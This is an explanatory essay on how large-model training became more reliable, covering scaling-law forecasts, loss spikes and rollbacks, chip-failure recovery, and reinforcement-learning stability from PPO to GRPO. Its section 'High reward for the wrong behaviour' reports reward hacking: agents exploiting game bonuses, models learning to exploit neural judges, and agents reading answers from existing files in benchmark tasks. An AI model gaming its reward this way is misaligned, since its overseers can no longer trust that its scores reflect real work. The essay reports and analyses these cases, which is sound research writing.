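Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, because each token requires two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. *Compute-intensive models*, a database of large training runs, applies this formula to Meta's Llama 3, whose 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens give 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply that the best ratio for a fixed compute budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. Since D = 20N, training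 takes 120N² operations, so a budget of 10²⁴ operations should be used to train a model of about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. With a budget 100 times larger, both numbers should be ten times larger.

Hoffmann and colleagues thought unsuitable learning-rate schedules had caused the error in Kaplan's results. Porian and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) and found other causes. Kaplan's team had not counted the computation in the last layer, had raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of small runs, and had not adjusted the optimiser to the size of the model. The accuracy of a scaling law therefore depends on how well the small runs behind it are tuned. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) also found a flaw in Hoffmann's 2022 formula. When they refitted it to data points recovered from the paper's graphs,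 they got different constants, though their fit still supported a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

Developers now often train small models on far more text than this ratio suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run once trained. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team trained one of them, with 3.7 billion parameters, on about 22 trillion tokens, or some 5,800 per parameter.

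### Forecasting a run before it finishes

OpenAI used a scaling law to forecast GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models trained by the same method, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any results from that run, and the forecast closely matched the final loss.

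Predictability is a form of training reliability because developers can rarely afford the usual test, which is to repeat a run of this size with another seed. Instead, they can compare the run with a forecast from smaller runs. This also helps expose bugs that don't stop training, because engineers have a reason to look for a fault if the large run's loss drifts above the forecast.

The K2 Team's results show how regular training can be. The team trained four models with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters on the same 22 trillion tokens, and used the same rules to set each model's hyperparameters according to its size. When the team divided each model's loss by its final level, the four curves nearly coincided, although this division only forces them to meet at the end. The team also used forecasts to choose its mixture of training text. The mixture that did best in models with 1.5 billion parameters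 was forecast to be the worst of three at 32 billion, though only by about two points on the average test score.

Planning of this kind is fairly new outside the largest companies. Marin, an open model-development project, says it did not plan the training phases for its 8-billion-parameter model in advance, but chose them as its schedule and data changed. In 2026 the project published a forecast of the loss for a much larger run before the run finished. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the forecast was 2.252 and the model's actual loss was lower. A forecast published beforehand is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, because nobody can adjust it to match the result.

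The loss is an incomplete measure of a model, however. OpenAI's report acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. During a later stage of training, the scores of K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model fell by about 28 percentage points on one test and 15 on another without a spike in the loss, then recovered by the next checkpoint tested.

### OPT-175B and PaLM: repairs by hand

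Meta's OPT-175B shows what a large training run was like in 2021. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team trained this 175-billion-parameter model, built to match OpenAI's GPT-3, on 992 graphics chips over about two months. Hardware faults led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. For each manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, took suspicious ones out of service and resumed from the last checkpoint.

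The loss also diverged several times, climbing without coming back down by itself. The engineers then returned to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. They chose the checkpoint by looking at the size of the signals in the last layer and at the loss scale. OPT's software stored many numbers in a 16-bit format with a narrow range, so it multiplied the loss by this scale to keep small gradients from rounding to zero. It cut the scale whenever a gradient became too large to store. A scale collapsing towards zero was therefore a sign of exploding gradients, and the engineers restarted from a point before the collapse.

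They tried other remedies while the run was under way. Tighter limits on the size of gradients helped early on. They also switched to plain stochastic gradient descent, but it soon stopped making progress, so they went back to AdamW, a version of Adam. The team chose the training text partly for stability, leaving out parts of one collection that seemed to make gradients spike in a model of 1.3 billion parameters.

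OPT's planned learning rate may have been part of the problem. Its peak was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, higher than the 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ the team used for a 66-billion-parameter model, although larger models generally need lower rates. The K2 Team later found that the best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. For 175 billion parameters, its figures give a peak of 0.5 to 0.65 × 10⁻⁴, about half of OPT's. The comparison is rough because the two projects differ in batch size and network design, but it suggests that a scaling rule for the learning rate could have spared the engineers some of their repairs.

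*OPT-175B*, a web page about the run, notes that the engineers' logbook is 114 pages long and estimates that the job ran 52–59% of the time. The estimate divides the computation the model needed by the highest speed the team reported, so the true share was higher if the chips usually ran more slowly.

Google had similar trouble with PaLM, a model of 540 billion parameters. Chowdhery and colleagues report in *PaLM* (2022) that the loss spiked about 20 times at irregular intervals, even though they limited the size of the gradients. Each time, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200–500 batches of text, and the spike did not return. When they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, there was no spike. The spikes evidently came from the combination of a particular batch and a particular state of the parameters, so cleaning the text alone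 would not have prevented them.

### Algorithms that keep training steady

OPT and PaLM already used some of the methods that steady training, including pre-normalisation. The 2017 transformer added each block's output to its input and then normalised the sum, which gives Norm(x + F(x)). Later designs normalise only the input to F, which gives x + F(Norm(x)). This keeps normalisation off the shortcut, as in a residual network, so the gradient can travel from the last layer to the first without being rescaled at every block.

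Another is gradient clipping, which is simpler here than the adaptive form used for image classifiers because the limit on the size of the whole gradient does not depend on the size of the parameters. With a limit of 1, a gradient of size 5 is scaled down to a fifth of its size and keeps its direction. This prevents one bad batch from moving the parameters very far, but it does not prevent every spike, as PaLM's training showed.

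Attention can also become unstable. If queries and keys grow during training, their scores grow too, and softmax gives nearly all the weight to one token. With scores of 20 and 0, the second token's weight is only about two billionths, so almost no gradient reaches it. Query-key normalisation limits the scores by rescaling queries and keys before multiplying them. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman et al., 2023) showed that small models have the same problem at high learning rates, and that the same remedy works there. Researchers could therefore study the problem without paying for very large runs.

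Many newer runs also use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps fewer digits than the one OPT used but covers a far wider range, so it does not need a loss scale.

Muon, an optimiser from 2024, updates a layer's parameters as a matrix, whereas Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Muon takes a running average of the gradient and factors it as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of the change in each direction. It drops Σ and uses UVᵀ as the update. Strengths of 10 and 0.1 would both become 1, so a few strong directions no longer dominate. Exact factoring would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications.

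The Chinese company Moonshot AI used Muon to train Kimi K2, a model of about a trillion parameters that is unrelated to K2-Horizon. In trials, attention scores exploded more often with Muon than with AdamW, so Moonshot added a correction called QK-Clip. After each step, if the largest score S in one part of the attention exceeds a limit τ of 100, QK-Clip multiplies the matrices that produce the queries and keys by √(τ/S). If S is 400, it multiplies both matrices by one half, which reduces the score to 100. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports pre-training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

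### Loss spikes in two runs of 2026

The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters but uses about 23 billion for each token. It is a mixture of experts, in which most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases, with AdamW and gradient clipping. Each pre-training step used about 34 million tokens.

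To count spikes, the team compared each step's loss y with recent history. Over a window covering the last 1% of the run, it calculated the median loss m and the MAD, the median distance of the losses from that baseline. The detector then computes

z = (y − m) / (1.4826 × MAD).

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the fluctuations follow a bell curve. Medians are useful because an earlier spike hardly affects them. An episode begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one mild case, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, about 15 times the usual fluctuation, and training continued unharmed.

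When a spike did more damage, the run went back to a checkpoint. The team counted a return as a rollback if it rewound more than 250 steps, the usual interval between checkpoints. There were 40 rollbacks, 35 of them after a spike episode, and the deepest discarded 4,217 steps, or just under 1% of the run. The team counted spikes both in the history of the finished model and on branches it had abandoned:

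| | Episodes in the model's history | Episodes on discarded branches | Share discarded | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 69% | 29 |
| Phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 35% | 11 |

A spike that came back on each attempt counts again each time, so the 69% is not the share of separate problems that rollbacks fixed.

A separate program checked the loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run if ten consecutive steps all had losses above 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2. Near the end of the first phase, around step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, higher than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. The run resumed from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again within a few steps of it. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past this point, but the loss spiked again later. The run kept failing near step 200,520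 and resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, until restarting from step 200,000 got it through.

The team deliberately set no limit on how many times the restarting program could retry from one checkpoint, so that an engineer could identify a bad checkpoint from repeated failures. Most of those forty attempts rewound only a few steps and are not counted among the 40 rollbacks, so that figure understates how often the run had to be restarted. The episode also fits PaLM's experience, since a deeper rollback probably let the run reach the same text with slightly different parameters.

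Spikes were hard to predict. The size of the gradient gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, when the spike may already have begun. Model size and data don't fully explain the spikes. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 43 rollbacks, while the 32-billion-parameter model, which read the same batches, needed 13. The team suspects that its constant learning rate allowed spikes to continue late in training. In the one model whose learning rate fell steadily, 91% of spike episodes came in the first 40% of the run, compared with 43–67% in the others.

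The Chinese company StepFun had a much smoother run. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports one isolated loss spike in training a mixture of experts with 196 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, using the Muon optimizer. In earlier experiments, the team had seen sharp spikes from which training did not recover, though resuming from a nearby checkpoint often avoided them. Simulations suggested that bfloat16, which keeps few digits, could occasionally make Muon's approximation very inaccurate. The team switched this one calculation to float16, which has a narrower range but keeps more digits, and these spikes stopped.

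In a second fault, the outputs of one or two experts in the last layers grew enormously while the others stayed normal. This didn't appear in the loss, but StepFun found it by tracking the ratio of the largest expert's output to the median. Shrinking the experts' parameters only delayed the growth, but limiting the signals inside each expert stopped it. StepFun's monitoring software handled nearly 6 million messages per training step and added only about a tenth of a second to each step.

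The two runs differ in optimiser, learning-rate schedule and design, so comparing them cannot show which of these made StepFun's smoother. Their spikes were also counted differently. K2-Horizon's detector includes one-step rises and discarded branches, whereas StepFun's single spike is the one that stands out on a plotted curve.

### When chips fail

In most large runs, every chip must finish its share of a step before any can start the next, because they all need the combined gradient, so one broken chip stops them all. Meta trained Llama 3's largest model on 16,384 chips, and *MoFa* (2025) recounts that the run had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Problems with the graphics chips, particularly their memory, caused more than half of these failures.

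Checkpoints limit the damage, but saving them also takes time. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GoCkpt*, add up the lost time as a share of useful training:

T_save/τ + τ/(2M) + T_load/M.

Here τ is the time between checkpoints, M is the average time between failures, and T_save and T_load are the times to save and reload a checkpoint. The middle term is there because a failure destroys half an interval's work on average. The total is smallest when τ = √(2 · M · T_save).

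Suppose saving a checkpoint pauses training for 30 seconds. With a failure every three hours, the best interval between saves is about 13 minutes, and saving and repeated work together take about 7.5% of the running time. With a failure every 18 minutes, the best interval is about four minutes and the share rises to about 24%, not counting the time to reload. *GoCkpt* shortens the pause by copying a checkpoint in pieces while training continues.

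The 18-minute figure is realistic for the largest clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Meta's production data that a job on 100,000 chips would fail that often. Another estimate, cited in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), is about 30 minutes. Restarting every chip takes up to ten minutes, partly because the chips all have to reconnect to one another. With a failure every 18 minutes, that can leave as few as 8 useful minutes in each 18, or 44%.

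The Meta team solves this by dividing the chips into replicas, groups that each hold a complete copy of the model and work on different text. If a chip fails, only its replica stops. The others leave it out of the combined gradient and continue training. To rejoin, the repaired replica copies the parameters that the others had at the start of the current step and contributes a gradient of zero at the end of it. It still receives the combined gradient, so it makes the same update as the others and ends the step with the same parameters.

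The test used about 98,000 chips in 12 replicas. If a failure stops all the chips for three minutes, and 11 of the 12 replicas work for the other seven minutes of the repair, the useful share of time is

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%.

The three-minute figure appears to depend on two repairs that the team had not yet retested at full scale. In the full-scale test, the failure stopped training for about three minutes, and the replica's return stopped it for another 100 seconds. With those figures, the same calculation gives about 72%, still far better than 44%. In trials on 256 chips, the model showed no lasting harm from losing and regaining replicas, but the full-scale test was too short to confirm this.

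The published figures for useful time can be set side by side, although the sources do not all measure it in the same way:

| Run | Chips | Useful share of time |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 2021 | 992 | 52–59% (estimate) |
| ByteDance, a three-month run | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Meta, a recurring job | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, restarting every chip | about 100,000 | 44% (estimate) |
| Meta, restarting one replica | about 100,000 | 80% (estimate) |

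The ByteDance figure comes from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Their system prioritizes removing a fault quickly over finding its exact cause. When ordinary tests fail to identify the bad machine, the system compares what the programs on all the machines are doing and replaces the whole group of suspect machines with tested spares. It can also undo recent changes to the training code, which is important because engineers keep changing the code during a run. Planned changes to code or data accounted for 17.3% of the recorded interruptions.

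Some faults produce wrong numbers instead of stopping a chip. In Meta's job on 32,000 chips, 37 interruptions of this kind came from seven machines, and some took engineers days to trace. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Faulty hardware can therefore cause a strange loss, which changing the learning rate would not fix.

Automatic recovery is less effective in some places than these figures suggest. *From Detection to Recovery* covers a cluster of 504 chips shared by five organisations, where automatic retries succeeded in four of 12 sequences (33%), compared with 12.5% for manual recovery. The sample is small, but a retry can't help if the underlying fault remains. Even a modest run may need several attempts. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a run that took seven segments because of engineering problems, although it was active for 27.8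 of its 29.5 days.

### How much instability is gone

Better algorithms seem to have removed most loss spikes from the steadiest runs. PaLM had about 20 spikes in 780 billion tokens, while Kimi K2 had none in 20 times as many tokens. But K2-Horizon had hundreds by the stricter count used for that run, so current methods do not guarantee a smooth run for a new project.

Hardware failures have become more frequent as clusters have grown, and almost all the improvement in handling them has been in recovery. Training OPT-175B on fewer than a thousand chips took at least 35 manual restarts. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that engineers had to intervene substantially only three times in 54 days on a cluster 16 times larger, and that software handled the other failures.

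## Reinforcement learning: from results that depended on the seed to predictable training

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and learns to choose actions that bring more of it. Unlike pre-training, where the text contains the right answer for every token, this method doesn't give the program right answers. It suits tasks where people can recognise success but can't spell out every correct move, such as winning a game or making a robot run. In 2017, training a robot twice with the same program could produce one that ran and one that ended up on its back. By 2025, researchers could forecast the later part of a language model's long training run from the first half.

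### Policy gradients and PPO

The agent's policy is a network that takes in the current situation, or state s, and gives each possible action a a probability π(a | s). The agent picks its actions at random according to these probabilities. After a batch of attempts, the training program moves the parameters in the direction

g = average of A · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely, and A is the advantage, or how much better the action turned out than expected. If the expected total reward was 5 and the agent got 8 after turning left, the advantage is 3, and turning left becomes more likely in that state. A negative advantage makes the action less likely. This way of updating the policy is called the policy gradient. A second network, the value network, usually provides the expectation by learning to predict the total reward from each state.

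The policy gradient is reliable only for small changes, because it comes from data that the old policy collected. Taking many steps on the same batch saves data but can wreck the policy. An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), limited how far the action probabilities could move in each update, at the cost of a complicated calculation. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simpler method, PPO. For each action, it calculates the ratio r of the new probability to the old one, and maximises the average of

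min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip keeps r between the two limits and ε is typically 0.2.

Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.10, and the action's advantage was 1. The objective grows until the new probability reaches 0.12, then stays at 1.2, so the gradient is zero beyond that point. With an advantage of −1, the gradient becomes zero once the probability falls below 0.08. Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction. If the probability of this bad action has risen to 0.15, the minimum makes the objective −1.5 instead of −1.2, so the gradient still lowers the probability.

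Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The average without clipping was negative because, on one task, training left the agent much worse than it started.

### Why results depended on the seed

Unlike an image classifier, which sees the same training pictures however badly it performs, a reinforcement learning agent gets its data from its own behaviour, so a poor policy collects poor data and may never find anything better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a run in which HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for its forward speed, learned to move along on its back. Irpan guesses that the robot first found that falling forward earned more reward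 than standing still, then that pushing hard enough to flip over earned even more, and that by then wriggling forward was easier to learn than getting up. The reward also carries little information, because it is a single number that is affected by luck and may arrive long after the action that earned it.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, measured how much results depended on the seed. They ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed so much that a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016. A reader who thought the curves came from different algorithms would have concluded that one was clearly better. The experiment shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do, because ten runs can be split into two groups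 of five in 126 ways and some splits will differ more than others. Many papers at the time used fewer than five seeds, and some reported only the best of their runs.

The choice of code mattered as well. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same hyperparameters and the same small network, five times each. These are the average rewards and their standard errors on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a one-legged robot:

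| Implementation of TRPO | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1939 ± 140 | 2674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2828 ± 70 |

The implementation that did worst on HalfCheetah did best on Hopper, so there was no single best one to adopt. Other choices that look harmless had similar effects. When the team enlarged PPO's policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 units, its average reward on Hopper fell from 2790 to 61. Each update changed the larger network's policy about 33 times as much, measured by KL divergence, so the old settings no longer suited it.

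Irpan's essay describes an experiment on one of the simplest tasks, balancing a pendulum. Seven of ten runs worked and three failed, although only the seed differed. Irpan counted this as success. Several software bugs had stretched the work to six weeks instead of the expected two or three. If a supervised program had done no better than chance in 30% of its runs, Irpan would have been confident that it had a bug. In reinforcement learning, the cause could as easily be a bad hyperparameter or bad luck, and the only way to find out was to do more runs. The essay also quotes Andrej Karpathy, who spent about six weeks getting a policy-gradient program to work half the time.

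Irpan still expected the method to work eventually, and listed ways it might. One was to train mostly with supervised learning and use reinforcement learning only for fine-tuning, as DeepMind had done in its first Go program, AlphaGo. Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had tackled most of the problems. These algorithms needed less data, handled poor local solutions better and could learn from people's preferences. But having more methods doesn't show that any of them works reliably when other people use it, and a 2020 study suggested that researchers often didn't know why their methods worked.

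### What made PPO better

PPO had outperformed TRPO, and most people credited clipping. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other differences in the standard PPO code that its paper mentioned only in passing or not at all. The code rescaled the rewards, for instance, normalised the observations, chose the starting parameters differently and lowered the learning rate during training. None of these depends on PPO, so the team could add them to TRPO or take them out of PPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each combination and task:

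| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, plain | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO, plain | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extra details | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO with the extra details | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |

On all three tasks, the largest effect of adding the implementation details was greater than the largest effect of switching algorithm. Researchers had been comparing plain TRPO with PPO as people actually used it, with the details included, which mixed up the two effects. Lipton and Steinhardt had criticized this habit of crediting the most novel of several changes in their 2018 paper, but it took an ablation study to expose it in this case.

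Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO without clipping but with the details, and it beat PPO with clipping but without the details on every task. Clipping still helped on Walker2d, where PPO with the details scored 3292 with clipping and 2867 without, a difference well outside the margin of error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that PPO does equally well with or without clipping. The result also seems to contradict Schulman and colleagues, who found that removing clipping was disastrous. Learning rates probably explain much of the difference. Schulman and colleagues removed clipping and left the other settings alone, whereas Engstrom's team searched for new settings and chose learning rates five to eight times lower than PPO's. If so, clipping mainly makes larger steps safe, much as batch normalisation does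 in image classifiers.

The survey describes two later studies, one from 2021 that trained 250,000 agents to compare design choices and one from 2022 that listed 37 details needed to reproduce PPO's results on Atari video games. According to the survey, the most consequential detail is how the program handles the end of an attempt, which may come because the robot fell over or because time ran out. After a fall, the future reward is zero, but at a time limit the robot could have kept running and earning reward. If it earns 1 point per step and each later step counts 1% less than the one before, the future reward is worth about 100 points, but a program that treats the time limit as a fall trains the value network to predict zero. The program doesn't crash, but the agent learns badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook published in August 2026, still warns that the implementation is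 part of the algorithm.

### Starting from a language model

The agents in these studies began with random parameters. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes reinforcement learning on a language model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The state is the question and the text written so far, and each action is the next token. DeepSeek gave the model problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. A program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the model's code on test cases, and rewarded correct results. A smaller program checked the format. The first model, R1-Zero, was given no human-written solutions during reinforcement learning.

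DeepSeek used a variant of PPO called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which has no value network. For a language model, the value network would be about as large as the model itself. It would also have a hard job, because it has to predict from half an answer whether the rest will be right, and a model that reasons at length often goes back and corrects itself. GRPO instead has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another. If answer i gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is

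Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose the model answers a question four times, and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the others less likely. If three answers are right and one is wrong, each right answer gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so each answer with the rarer outcome has the stronger effect. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

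This shows why it helps to start with a model that sometimes succeeds. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

DeepSeek used groups of 16. If each answer has a probability p = 0.15 of being correct, about 93% of groups give the model something to learn from. If p is one in a million, only about one group in 60,000 does. A network with random parameters would do far worse, because it would almost never write a sentence. Pre-training had replaced most of the random exploration that an agent trained on HalfCheetah needed. The reward was also much less noisy than a score from a simulated robot, since the same answer to the same question always gets the same reward.

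On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The new algorithm, GRPO, was probably not the main reason. When DeepSeek compared it with PPO on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse with one hyperparameter at its usual value, but nearly caught up once the team tuned it. GRPO's benefit was that it needed less memory and tuning. For the final R1 model, the team set the clipping limit ε to 10 instead of PPO's usual 0.2, so a token's probability could rise elevenfold before clipping took effect. A lower limit had discarded the gradient for many tokens, but the team warned that a higher one could make training unstable.

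### Forecasting a run

One rising curve doesn't show that the next run will follow it. Nor does it tell a developer what ten times as much computation would bring, which scaling laws had made possible in pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on this problem. They trained mainly a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and every 100 steps they measured how often it solved 1,000 problems kept out of training. The success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

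R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the computation used, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation at which half of the total gain has arrived, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In their largest run, the fitted values were A = 0.645, C_mid = 10,909 chip-hours and B = 1.70. With a starting rate of 0.30, chosen here for illustration, the formula gives:

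| Chip-hours | Share of the total gain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 0.37 |
| 10,909 | 50% | 0.47 |
| 50,000 | 93% | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 0.64 |

The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours, leaving out the earliest stretch, and then continued the run to 100,000. The results stayed close to the forecast. However, the curve was already nearly flat by the halfway point and predicted a further rise of at most about three percentage points, whatever the starting rate. The test therefore mostly showed that the run would level off where the curve predicted and would not break down. Neither was certain in advance, since a power law, the form that works for pre-training, gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same data, and several other recipes did break down.

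Khatri and colleagues also trained the model three times with their final recipe, ScaleRL, to see how much the fitted ceiling varied. It moved by no more than 0.015, and they adopted 0.02 as the margin of error for comparing methods. This figure can't be compared directly with Henderson's, because it comes from only three runs and from an 8-billion-parameter model solving school mathematics rather than a robot learning to walk. Still, it means that researchers working on this kind of problem can tell a real improvement of five points from the effect of a lucky seed.

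One of the largest improvements came from reducing rounding differences between two programs. To save time, developers use one program to generate answers and another to train the model, on separate chips. The programs round their sums differently, so they can give the same token different probabilities. PPO and related methods use a ratio, r, which is the training program's probability divided by the generating program's. If the first is 0.010 and the second is 0.012, r is 0.83 instead of 1 even though the model hasn't changed, and the update is wrong. Calculating the last layer in 32-bit numbers in both programs, a fix that the company MiniMax had introduced, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

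But when the team removed the fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well. The recipe used a different loss that was less sensitive to errors in r, which apparently made the fix unnecessary for this model. The fix still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. Removing most of the recipe's other parts, one at a time, also hardly changed the ceiling, though it usually slowed training. A paper that tested only one of these changes on an older recipe could have reported a large gain that disappeared in a newer one.

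Using more computation for larger batches, longer answers or a larger model raised the ceiling. Increasing the batch from 512 to 2,048 answers per step raised it from 0.605 to 0.645, and allowing longer answers raised it from 0.610 to 0.645. The larger model had a ceiling of 0.710 and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the training computation. Larger batches and longer answers slowed progress at first, so a developer who judged them by a short run would have rejected them.

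Stability still depended on the training recipe. The team's starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 chip-hours, and one modelled on DeepSeek's after about 6,000. Before a breakdown, a growing share of answers usually ran past the length limit and got cut off. Once that share passed 10–15%, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. Runs with another loss function, GSPO, sometimes failed suddenly partway through. Going back to a checkpoint rescued the small model but not the large one, and the team looked for a bug but found none. Starting from a pre-trained model evidently makes reinforcement learning easier, but training can still become unstable.

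### Conditions for a stable run

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for general conditions for stable training, using about 120,000 chip-hours of experiments on three language models. They found that stability depended mostly on how hard the problems were for the model, whether the objective included terms to control how varied the model's outputs were, and how the learning rate changed with the batch size.

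The settings that keep training stable can depend on how hard the problems are for the model. When one model was trained on problems it already solved 30–60% of the time, it tended to settle on one way of answering and then stop improving. A bonus for varied output, together with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, prevented this. When the same model was trained on problems it solved at most about 6% of the time, the bonus and penalty made training unstable, and the model did better without them. Leaving out both was also the most stable choice for a mixture of easy and hard problems.

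For the third condition, the team found that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the number of answers per step. They used a rate of 10⁻⁶ for 1,024 answers, so the rate for 8,192 answers, eight times as many, should be √8, or about 2.8, times as high. Training was unstable when they raised the rate eightfold and slow when they left it unchanged.

Stable settings let Cheng and colleagues work out how to divide a fixed compute budget between more answers per question and more training steps. The best number of answers per question grew with the budget, then levelled off at around 512 for the easier problems and at a lower number for the harder ones. The extra answers mainly raised pass^4 (success on all four attempts) on the easier problems and pass@4 (success on at least one) on the harder ones. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve consistency directly, provided the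 model can already solve the training problems some of the time.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at problems it could already solve. Even in stable runs on the easier set, the success rate on some problems fell from at least 30% to near zero because updates that helped with other problems interfered with them. Sampling more answers per question made the gains more even. When trained only on very hard problems, the model lost the ability to solve many easy ones, and mixing in some easier problems largely prevented this. Most published curves show the average reward, which would hide such losses.

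### High reward for the wrong behaviour

A stable run reliably increases the reward, but the reward may not capture what people want. Irpan collected examples from the period when training often failed. In a boat-racing game, the agent could earn more points by collecting bonuses over and over than by finishing the race, so it never finished. Researchers who wanted a robot arm to lift a block rewarded it for the height of the block's bottom face, and it learned to tip the block over. A model that Salesforce trained to maximise an automatic score for summaries got the best score but wrote broken sentences, so the company chose a different model. Irpan thought at the time that such cases were the exception, and that agents more often got stuck in some useless habit. Better training makes agents much less likely to get stuck, but it doesn't correct a poorly chosen reward.

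DeepSeek planned R1's training around this risk. For reasoning problems, the team did not use a neural network as the judge because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long runs. Qualities such as helpfulness have no exact test, so the team judged them with networks trained on preferences between answers. They used these networks only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that more steps could lead the model to exploit the judge. For these tasks, the quality of the reward limited how long they could train, however steady the optimisation was. They described the problem as unsolved.

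Checking answers with a program is harder to fool, but it works for fewer tasks. DeepSeek's checks for mathematics compared only the final answer, so a wrong argument that happened to reach the right number earned full reward. The team left out proofs because they were too difficult to check automatically. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns full reward a quarter of the time. Programs that grade longer tasks can have worse flaws. Nadgir and colleagues found in 2026 that in some CORE-Bench tasks, an agent could read the answer from existing files. If a training task had the same fault, copying the answer would earn as much reward as running the experiment, and the reward curve would look just as smooth.

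## Chat assistants: from fragile prompts to everyday use

A chat assistant is a language model that answers questions and carries out requests written in ordinary language. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, which isn't enough to make it an assistant, because the text after a question on the web may be an answer, a joke or more questions. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, could do many tasks after pre-training alone, but only if the user set up the prompt in the right way.

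### GPT-3 and its prompts

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model to continue. To sort film reviews, a GPT-3 user might write a few reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and then a new review without a label. The answer was whichever of the two words the model rated more probable as the next token. Nobody had to retrain the model, so even people without technical skills could build a prototype quickly.

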